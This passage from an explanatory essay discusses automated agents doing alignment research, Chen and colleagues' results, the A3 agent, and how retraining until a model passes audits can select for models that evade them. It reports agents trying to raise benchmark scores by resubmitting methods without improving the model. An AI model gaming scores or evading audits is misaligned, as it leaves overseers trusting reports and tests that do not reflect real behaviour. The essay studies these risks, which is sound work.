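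The agents did better on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 percent for alignment on the automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) with minimal human intervention.

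Chen and colleagues first published their results as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the evidence better. Researchers already knew about all ten failures and could measure them. Chen and colleagues point out that without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise. They also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

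Some agents also tried to raise their scores without improving the model. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. But a developer that judges a fix only by its score has to worry about such cheating more than one that also knows why the fix should work.

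A diagnosis can also make it safer to trust a model that has passed its tests. Suppose an audit catches 90 percent of misaligned models and passes every aligned one. If a company understands the cause of a failure, half of its retraining attempts might produce an aligned model. Out of 200 attempts, 100 aligned models and 10 misaligned ones would pass, so 9 percent of the passing models would be misaligned. A company that retrains without knowing the cause might succeed only one time in 20. Out of 200 attempts, 10 aligned models and 19 misaligned ones would pass the same audit, so about two thirds of the passing models would be misaligned.

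Those invented numbers apply only if the audit stays equally good, and Anthropic's bumpers essay warns that it might not. Each time a company retrains a model until it passes the same tests, the company selects slightly for models that can evade them. Bowman thinks a developer with many excellent, varied tests might retrain this way thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be too many. A good diagnosis would mean fewer repetitions are needed.

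Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations to forecast failures in the next generation that have no benchmark yet. If the forecaster learned from published postmortems, it would have the same problem as a human reader of the record, because it would learn to predict the kinds of failure that developers publish. A developer could instead train it on internal logs of every failure its staff had noticed, explained or not, but those logs would still omit the failures that everyone had missed.
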